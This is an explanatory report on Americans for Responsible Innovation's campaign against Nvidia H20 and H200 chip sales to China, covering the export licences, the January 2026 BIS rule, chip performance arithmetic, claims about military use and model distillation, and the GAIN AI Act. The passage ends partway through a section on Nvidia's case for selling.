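# Americans for Responsible Innovation's opposition to Nvidia H20 and H200 chip sales to China

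## The chips, the export licences and the decisions ARI opposed

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a US nonprofit that lobbies the federal government on AI policy. Its president is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend spoke for it as executive director when its chip campaign began. ARI works on consumer protection (children, companion bots, scams, privacy), national security, and the misuse or misalignment of powerful AI systems. As part of its national security work, which includes keeping America's lead in AI, ARI has since April 2025 opposed letting Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H20 and H200 processors to China.

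The US government restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July, asked for a share of the revenue in August, and in December allowed sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. A formal rule followed in January 2026.

### Export licences and the reason for the H20

An export licence is the government's permission to ship a given product to a given buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which commercial technologies with military uses need one. It lists the controlled products, most of them defined by technical thresholds, and the countries to which each control applies. A company whose product crosses a threshold applies to BIS and states the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, then approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions.

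An exporter's chance of getting a licence depends heavily on the review policy. A "presumption of denial" means officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while "case-by-case review" means they start with no default answer. BIS can also write to a single company to tell it that a named product now needs a licence, without changing the published list.

The Biden administration began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022, and Nvidia and its rival AMD redesigned products to comply, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). In October 2023 BIS introduced a new measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers therefore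 scores 800. Chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, and lower limits applied to chips with high performance for their area.

Nvidia's H20 was "specially designed to meet U.S. export limits for China", Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400, where one of the lower tiers began. The score did not include memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its processors each second, so Nvidia could cut the computing speed and keep the fast memory.

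Nvidia's published specifications give roughly these figures for the H20, for two other chips of the same Hopper generation, and for the B200 from the later Blackwell generation:

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 |
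| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 |

Computing speed matters most for training, when developers build a model from data. Memory limits how large a model, and how many users' conversations, one chip can hold. Bandwidth matters most for inference, when the finished model produces answers, because a language model writes one small piece of text (a token) at a time and the chip has to read through the model's parameters for each one. With a single user and a model whose parameters fill 70 gigabytes, this limits an H20 to about 57 tokens per second, an H100 to about 48 and an H200 to about 69. The H20 can therefore generate text faster than the H100 in this case, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed.

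The H200 has no such weakness. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200. That is close to the ratio of the two scores in the table.

### From the H20 restriction to the H200 approval

ARI entered the dispute on Friday 11 April 2025 with a letter asking BIS to restrict the H20. MacKenzie wrote in ARI's own announcement, *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*, that Chinese technology firms had by then ordered $16 billion worth of the chips. The following Tuesday, the Commerce Department confirmed that H20 exports would need a licence. MacKenzie quotes Gastfriend in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s* as calling this "a smart move by the Trump Administration".

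ARI's letter did not prompt the requirement. Nvidia told investors in a securities filing that the government had notified it of the requirement on 9 April, two days before ARI sent the letter. The notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data), so it closed the gap that Nvidia had designed the H20 to use.

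The restriction lasted three months. In July 2025 the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, which undid the measure ARI had just applauded. The licence requirement stayed in place, but the government promised to grant the licences.

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from China sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 chip. President Trump confirmed the deal on 11 August. Critics immediately questioned whether the government could legally charge for an export licence. The deal also meant the government would earn money from exports that ARI had asked it to stop.

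On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25% of the sales. Blackwell chips stayed off limits. ARI had already objected to sales of the H20, which Nvidia built to satisfy the export rules. It also opposed sales of the H200, which Nvidia had designed without regard to those rules.

### The rule of 13 January 2026

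BIS turned the announcement into a regulation five weeks later. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026), a client note by four lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, describes how the rule works. It took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for a narrow class of chips: those on commercial sale in the United States by 13 January 2026, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls well below both limits, while the B200 exceeds both. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named alongside the H200 as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's published figures, and officials seem to have set the TPP limit to include it.

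An application under the rule goes through these steps:

1. The exporter certifies that it has enough of the chips to fill existing and new US orders without delay, and supplies data in support. It also certifies that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better products for US users.
2. The exporter vouches for the buyer. The sale must involve no prohibited military or weapons-related user, and the buyer must screen its own customers and secure the chips against unauthorised remote use. The exporter also lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places who would rent time on the chips.
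3. An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and with no financial tie to the parties, tests a representative sample to confirm that the chips match the application.
4. The exporter reports how many units it has shipped within the United States and certifies that the computing power sent to China and Macau will stay at or below 50% of the computing power shipped to US customers.
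5. BIS weighs the exporter, the buyer and the national security interest, and decides.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, welcomed the first condition. She argued that because US demand for AI chips far exceeded supply, BIS would "not approve a single license" for H200 sales to China if it applied the rule in good faith.

The laboratory test also allows the United States to collect a tariff on the chips. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so a chip that goes to an American laboratory on its way to China has to enter the United States first. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X, aimed at chips that enter the country only to be re-exported. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes that the test and the tariff together work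 as a 25% export fee, and that this route may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

How many chips does the cap allow? CNAS's answer, about 890,000, recurs throughout the debate, and the working behind it is short. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and CNAS took two million of them to be H200s. AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of another 97,000 H200s. Together that makes about 2.1 million H200-equivalents worldwide. CNAS assumed that US customers had bought 85% of them:

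2.1 million × 0.85 ≈ 1.8 million sold in the United States

1.8 million × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 allowed to China

The 85% is the least certain figure in the estimate, because CNAS had no sales records for the two chips and inferred it from the US share of the world's AI supercomputers outside China in early 2025. Without AMD's contribution, the overall estimate drops to 850,000 H200-equivalents. It rises to 2.3 million if the government also licenses every other chip that falls under the thresholds, such as the H100.

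CNAS based its calculation on cumulative domestic sales up to January 2026, although *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the base as domestic sales of "a little under two million last year". American buyers have moved on to newer chips and cumulative H200 sales have levelled off, so the 890,000 cap is close to a fixed total rather than an annual allowance. BIS measures the 50% in computing power. For a single model such as the H200, this is the same as counting chips, but an exporter who sends a stronger chip uses up the allowance faster.

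The cap binds exporters who apply under the rule, but CNAS cautions that the administration can change the rule at any time or approve exports above the threshold.

### Approvals, deliveries and Nvidia's halt

Export licence applications are normally confidential, so for most of 2026 outsiders could not tell how BIS was using the rule. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the China records for Nvidia and AMD. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr gives the exact figure as 879,868, about 26% of the request.

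The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD received permission to sell 75,000 each to a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary and the ride-hailing company DiDi, among others. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Those four companies' licences cover 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

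The approved total is very close to CNAS's 890,000. This may well be a coincidence, because the AMD licences are hard to reconcile with the cap. The three AMD licences above total 225,000 chips, more than twice the number of MI325Xs CNAS believed AMD had sold worldwide. If those licences are for MI325Xs, either AMD's US sales were much larger than CNAS estimated, or BIS counts both makers' chips against a single total, or AMD could never have used the licences in full.

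Accounts differ on how carefully BIS worked. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, responded to the committee's release by citing a review of more than half a year, with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Both accounts can be true, since staff could have been pressed to hurry at the end of a long review.

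BIS marked the transactions in its tables of 11 May 2026 as "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also holding back purchases. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under import licences that China granted case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

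The trade then became substantial for a single quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November 2026. The company disclosed in the same results that it had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026), and its forecast for the current quarter includes no revenue from these sales. On 16 November, the Commerce Department had issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad.

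As of early December 2026, Blackwell chips remain barred from China. Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments while it still had US approval, so the halt appears to be its own decision, which it could presumably reverse without a new rule. Its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in the autumn but has since returned to the post. On 4 December, the industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) nevertheless wrote in *No Red Flags* that "the status quo is not coming back". They cited concern in Congress about smuggling and said companies in the supply chain had grown wary of anything to do with China.

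## Whether the chips would strengthen China's AI and its military

ARI made its security case in three letters. On 11 April 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked the Commerce Department to restrict the H20, over Carson's signature alone. On 28 July, after the administration had promised to license the chip again, Carson and 19 others asked the department to reverse course. In April 2026 Gastfriend wrote to the White House science office, this time about advanced chips in general. The letters and the research around them make four claims:

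1. The H20 is a strong chip for inference, and inference now drives much of the progress in AI.
2. The H200 is better at both inference and training, so selling it would add far more to China's computing power.
3. Chips that Chinese civilian companies buy will end up serving the Chinese military.
4. Chinese developers who copy American models by querying them in bulk also need chips.

The two 2025 letters deal only with the H20, so the figures on the H200 come from think tanks and not from ARI.

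### The signatories of July 2025

Eight signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's 28 July letter worked at think tanks: Oren Cass of American Compass, Michael Brown of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, Liza Tobin of CNAS, and Mark Montgomery and Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Another eight signed as former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; Stewart Baker, once general counsel of the National Security Agency; and David Feith, a former deputy assistant secretary of state. The others were an investor, a consultant, the editor of a policy journal, and Carson, who had been acting under secretary of defence, as MacKenzie notes in ARI's press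 release.

The signatories knew defence and China policy well, but they took their main technical claim from an Institute for Progress paper that Fist co-wrote. Some of the evidence for ARI's position therefore comes from the same small circle of people as the campaign.

### Whether the H20 is obsolete

ARI told officials in April 2025 that experts considered the H20 "significantly more powerful for inference tasks" than the H100, which the United States had already banned from China. The July signatories repeated the point. Their source, the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, puts the advantage at 20%, a figure taken from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). The comparison in ARI's campaign therefore goes back to a single estimate published in November 2023, when Nvidia had product samples but had not yet begun mass production.

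The estimate is plausible. Dividing memory bandwidth by the size of a 70-gigabyte model gives 57 tokens per second for the H20 and 48 for the H100, a 19% lead that almost exactly matches the campaign's figure. Memory bandwidth sets this limit only during "decode", the stage of inference when the chip generates its answer. During "prefill", the earlier stage when the chip processes the whole prompt at once, computing power usually limits speed, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

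The 19% figure is also based on a single user. Providers normally serve many users together, which is called batching. The chip reads the model once to generate one token in every conversation, so total output grows with the number of users until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading.

Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. Each token then takes about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the model and about 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic per user, so it reaches its ceiling at about 37 users. An H100 reaches its own at about 295. The upper limits on total output, in tokens per second for all users together, are roughly these:

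| Simultaneous users | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| 30 | 1,710 | 1,440 | 2,060 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 | 6,860 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. The table makes the H100 look somewhat better than it is, since each conversation needs its own memory, and a 70-gigabyte model leaves only 10 gigabytes free on an H100, compared with 26 on an H20. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), an engineering paper on the H20, supports ARI here because it places text generation at realistic loads below the point where the H20's weak arithmetic begins to matter.

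The same paper calls the H20 weak for prefill. In this example, an H20 would take at least 4.7 seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt, while an H100 would take about 0.7 seconds. The H20 is just as far behind in training, which also depends on arithmetic.

Chips also fall short of their specifications in practice. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 serving a small model to one user reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's much cheaper L4 reached about 81%. The paper did not test the H20. But if an H100 cannot use all its bandwidth, the H20, a similar chip with slightly more, may not be 19% faster for a single user. The claim that the H20 is faster than the H100 at inference is therefore true of only some inference work.

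ARI's April letter names three uses of inference in building better models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Test-time compute is the computation a finished model uses to reason at length before it answers. All three require generating many tokens, which is the work the H20 does best.

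The Institute for Progress converted the $16 billion of Chinese orders into about 1.3 million H20s, more than six times the 200,000 chips then in Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. That comparison treats each H20 as equal to an H100. In computing speed, which matters more for training models, 1.3 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus, which would have been unremarkable by American standards. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, they equal about 1.6 million H100s, which would have been an enormous addition.

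The administration argued that the H20 was old. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called it a "deprecated chip" in July 2025 (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). In August, Trump called it "obsolete" and said China already had it in a different form (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*). This is a fair description of the H20 as a training chip, but it does not answer the argument about memory, which the administration had accepted in April when its notice to Nvidia singled out chips with the H20's memory bandwidth. Five Democratic senators pointed to the same reversal in their protest. A Commerce Department spokesperson replied that the Biden administration had let H20s flow "freely into China" and that Trump's was the first to require a licence (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China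 amid criticism from Democratic senators*).

### How much the H200 would add

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before Trump approved H200 sales, calls the chip almost six times as powerful as the H20.

The Institute for Progress thinks Trump's decision to hold back the newer Blackwell chips matters less than it seems, because a buyer can link many weaker chips together. Performance per dollar then matters more than the performance of each chip. The institute estimates that a Chinese company could build a training cluster from H200s that matches an American cluster of B300s, the top Blackwell chip, for about 50% more money. At the rental prices the institute uses, an H200 server provides slightly more memory bandwidth per dollar than a B300 server, with 1.70 terabytes per second for each dollar of its hourly price compared with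 1.55.

Nvidia, however, claims in its marketing that its GB200 system outperforms the H200 by a factor of 30 at inference. The institute reduces this factor to 1.7 in three steps. It divides by 2 because Nvidia's figure is based on the GB200 calculating with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot do and few developers yet use fully. It divides by 3.5 because Nvidia linked the H200s poorly in the comparison, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper.

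Two of these steps are open to doubt. First, the better links belong to a system that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Without them, industry experts told the institute, H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwells for the same work on typical large mixture-of-experts models, which split their parameters into many groups and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, builds such models. Second, the price step seems to favor the H200, because the institute lists an eight-chip B200 server at only 1.6 times the price of an H200 server. GB200 systems may cost more, but at that ratio Blackwell's remaining advantage would be 2.7 instead of 1.7.

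The institute also estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, it would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. That range is wide mainly because it is unclear how many chips China would want and how far American companies would learn to use 4-bit arithmetic. The estimate also assumes Chinese subsidies of up to $15 billion. BIS capped the sales a month later, so the unlimited scenario does not describe the policy the government adopted.

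IAPS estimated that if China bought all of the roughly 890,000 chips allowed under the cap, its total processing power would rise by over 250% relative to the projection for 2026. This implies that China would otherwise have the equivalent of at most about 356,000 H200s. That is low for a whole country, since the 1.46 million H20s that the Institute for Progress believed were installed by the end of 2025 would alone equal about 218,000 H200s in computing speed, before counting any other chips. The baseline seems to be one year's new supply rather than everything already running. If so, China's total stock would grow by much less than 250%.

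According to IAPS, 280,000 H200s would let DeepSeek match Colossus 2, xAI's newer data centre, as it stood in March 2026. IAPS also says that with 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. Both figures exceed the largest Nvidia allotments reported from the House committee's records, which were 75,000 chips per buyer. DeepSeek was not among the buyers named.

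Actual deliveries were smaller still. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would amount to 96,000 chips at an illustrative price of $25,000 each. On IAPS's scale, that is an increase of about 27%, and the buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. The estimates of a transformed Chinese AI industry are based on the volume of sales the policy permits, and trade so far has been about a tenth of that.

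### Whether civilian chips reach the military

The July signatories accepted that the biggest buyers of the H20 were "nominally civilian companies", but they fully expected China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) to use both the chips and the AI models that run on or are trained with them. They based this on "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of moving technology between the commercial economy and the armed forces. The PLA might obtain the chips themselves or use models that a civilian company had trained on them, and the evidence for these two routes differs.

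DeepSeek is the main example of the second route. The signatories quoted the State Department as saying that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. That overstates their source, a Reuters story published by NDTV as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which attributes the statement to one senior State Department official interviewed on condition of anonymity. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, a claim Reuters could not verify.

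Later work supports the claim more firmly. According to IAPS, scholars have documented dozens of PLA tenders for tools built on DeepSeek models. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the Commerce Department about military hospitals and defence mobilisation offices that reportedly used the models. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so the PLA could have obtained them without the company's help, but the official told Reuters that DeepSeek's support went beyond making them available.

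Moolenaar's letter also connects the models to American chips. Nvidia's internal records show that its engineers helped DeepSeek train its V3 model efficiently on H800s, a China-specific chip that Nvidia could legally sell there until 2023. At the time, DeepSeek was on no US blacklist and no public information linked it to the army. Moolenaar concluded that an exporter cannot reliably promise that no military user will benefit, as the H200 rule requires. This is the best example for ARI's side because it involves a lawful product, an ordinary commercial customer and later military use. However, the reported military uses are mostly administrative or medical, and accounts of command and intelligence work describe tests and plans more than working systems.

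For the chips themselves, most of the evidence comes from public tenders:

- Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese tenders and academic papers in December 2025, according to NDTV's *Explained* (2025). The PLA Air Force Medical University wanted eight H200s for medical AI and biosurveillance research. Beihang University, which is under US sanctions for its defence work, wanted to rent computing power of the same class. Most of the other buyers were civilian.
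- The business-intelligence firm WireScreen examined 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found some 500 attempts by military units to get Nvidia hardware, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* relates from a *New York Times* report. The units worked on nuclear explosion simulations, war games and cyberattacks, among other things.
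- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says their academic status obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies.

A tender proves that a unit wanted a chip, but not that it received one. None of these records shows that a licensed H20 or H200 reached a military unit. Most of them concern chips that were already banned, so they also show that a ban does not stop small purchases.

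In July 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson said the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the government had full visibility of every sale (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China*, 2025). In its reply to Moolenaar, the company said that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology (The Standard, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Nvidia's Rizzo dismissed the WireScreen findings, saying that advanced AI systems use at least a hundred thousand chips and that the tenders covered a tiny fraction of that.

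The WireScreen records are hard to reconcile with the claim that the Chinese military would avoid American chips, since its units kept requesting them, sometimes by name. Rizzo's point about quantity is stronger, though it can support either side. A laboratory that needs eight chips can get them on the grey market whether or not BIS issues licences. Licensing matters for large data centres, which belong to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies. American officials would struggle to find out whether the army rents time there. IAPS considers it almost impossible to verify who uses a chip, and for what, once it is inside China. The "full visibility" that Nvidia described covers the sale but little that happens after the chips enter the country.

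### Whether copying American models takes Chinese chips

In April 2026, ARI added an argument about distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies legitimately distill their own models, but in February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using the technique to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities" (Connecticut Public, 2026). Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, released a memorandum describing "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, mainly from China.

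Gastfriend replied the following Monday that a government serious about stopping the copying "must be equally serious" about the computing infrastructure behind it, and asked the administration to bar exports of advanced chips that could help, according to Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China*. His letter covers distillation, training on the resulting data, and running the finished model.

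Querying an American model takes almost no hardware on the Chinese side, because the American company's servers compute the answers. Training on the answers takes more, but perhaps not very much. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, the data would total 32 billion tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on one pass through that data would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations, at the usual six operations per parameter per token. H200s working at 40% of their peak speed would need about 2,500 chip-hours, or one day for about a hundred chips. DeepSeek's full training of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, more than a thousand times as many.

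The figures are only illustrative, and a developer could follow the copying with long and expensive reinforcement learning. But Chinese buyers already seek quantities of a hundred chips on the grey market, so an export ban seems unlikely to prevent this step. ARI's argument is stronger for the steps before and after copying, because the developer first needs a capable model to improve and later needs a great deal of inference hardware to offer the result to millions of users.

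Defense One's reporter similarly wrote that limits on chips could slow China's efforts but probably would not halt them. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It proposes combining export controls with controls on access to the models themselves. Kratsios said that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

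Washington's first measures targeted the copying more directly. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes how Kratsios's memorandum commits the administration to sharing information and coordinating defences. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before the memorandum would authorise sanctions on those responsible. Both measures could work against a developer that already has all the chips it needs.

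## Whether the sales would hurt or help American industry

ARI also argues that making chips for China leaves fewer for American companies. Nvidia replies that it can supply both, and that keeping it out of China would give the market to Huawei, its main Chinese rival.

Both arguments depend on whether Nvidia can make as many chips as it can sell. If it can't, each chip for China displaces another customer's order, but a ban costs Nvidia little because another customer will buy the chip. If it can, the sales to China take no chips from American buyers, and a ban costs Nvidia the full revenue from those sales.

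### Whether chips for China displace American orders

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces the processors on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single unit, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these stages limits how many chips Nvidia can deliver.

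On 9 September 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They argued that the H20, and the scaled-down Blackwell chips then under discussion for China, needed the same scarce memory and packaging as chips for American firms. Carson and Oren Cass, who signed the letter, cited a 12-month wait for Blackwell chips in late 2024 and forecasts that packaging would stay a bottleneck through 2028. They also quoted Huang, who had told investors in August: "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out."

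Nvidia had already disputed that reading of Huang's remark. It said in early September that its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had, but that Nvidia could still fill new orders without delay. It also denied that the H20 reduced its supply of other chips. Kratsios had said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years, according to *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

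SiliconANGLE's *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs* (2025) says Nvidia reported in autumn 2025 that it had more than $500 billion of orders for its current chips through the end of 2026, not counting China. Customers order far ahead, so a backlog doesn't prove a shortage, but it is hard to believe that American buyers could have had all the Blackwell chips they wanted immediately.

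The H200 raises a separate question, because it is an older product. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the H200 doesn't compete with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest line, because the two have "separate and distinct supply chains". The published specifications support Howell on Vera Rubin, but much less on Blackwell, which Howell leaves out of the comparison:

| | H200 | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
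|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 5-nanometre family | 5-nanometre family | 3-nanometre |
| Memory | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM4 |
| TSMC packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L |

Blackwell, Nvidia's main product until Vera Rubin began shipping in the second half of 2026, uses the same memory as the H200 and a closely related manufacturing process. Howell also writes that Nvidia "is prioritizing capacity" for its newer chips, which suggests the older and newer lines share some capacity after all.

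If memory or wafers limit Nvidia's production and it could use them for Blackwell chips instead, making H200s for China would deprive the United States of more computing power than China gained. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of memory and a B200, a Blackwell chip, carries 180, so the memory in 100 H200s would equip about 78 B200s. At 2.27 times the H200's computing speed, those 78 chips would do the work of about 178 H200s. If wafers are the bottleneck, the figure falls to about 114, because a B200 contains two processors, each roughly as large as the H200's.

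These are worst cases, since they assume every input could move freely from one product to the other. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China have also been small, at $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, or about 2% of its data-centre revenue. ARI's supply argument is therefore plausible for sales near the 890,000-chip cap, but the sales Nvidia has reported can't have delayed many American orders.

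### The GAIN AI Act

ARI's remedy was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to a "country of concern." Chipmakers would also have had to certify that the export would not create a backlog for American customers or reduce the production capacity available to them.

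The countries of concern were those under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and those that hosted an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities. According to ARI and American Compass, the bill did not restrict sales to American allies.

The right to buy first would have had little effect on H20 sales, since an American company that can buy an H200 has no reason to want the weaker chip. The certificate about production capacity would have mattered more for the H20.

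Carson and Cass argued that if chips were as plentiful as Nvidia said, the company could easily supply its American customers and then sell to China, so the bill it opposed would cost it nothing. Howell counters in the earlier CSIS commentary that the licensing paperwork could delay deliveries to everyone, and quotes Sacks's warning that "excessive bureaucratic delays are a gift for Huawei". That is a fair objection to slow licensing, but not to serving American buyers first.

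CSIS makes a better objection, that the bill would ration chips that posed no security threat and so protect American chip buyers in the name of national security. ARI's letter is open to this criticism because it asks Congress to keep "American innovators at the front of the line".

Commercial interests also shaped the dispute. Microsoft publicly supported the bill in November 2025. It buys huge quantities of Nvidia's chips and competes with Chinese cloud companies, so it stood to gain from priority for American customers. Nvidia opposed the bill and said it would "never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world".

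The White House took Nvidia's side. Sacks urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the measure, and the administration feared it would undermine its strategy of flooding global markets, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still passed it on 9 October in its version of the annual defence bill, the NDAA. The House version had no equivalent.

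ARI's allies tried again around the end of October, in the week that Trump met Xi Jinping, when a coalition of former officials and policy experts asked congressional leaders to keep the measure, as MacKenzie wrote in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*. The coalition included Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, and five people who had signed ARI's July letter on the H20: Pottinger, Feith, Baker, Cass and Carson. Carson's advice was to "sell the chips to U.S. labs first".

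Two people cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) said the bill had lost momentum by early December, and MeriTalk confirmed that the final NDAA agreement left it out. BIS then required similar certificates about American orders and factory capacity in its January 2026 rule. This gave ARI part of its remedy, but the rule also opened the way for H200 sales, which ARI opposed, and gave American customers no formal right to buy first.

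### Nvidia's case for selling

When Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia praised the decision for letting the American chip industry "compete to support high paying jobs and manufacturing in America". It said sales to vetted commercial customers struck "a thoughtful balance that is great for America".

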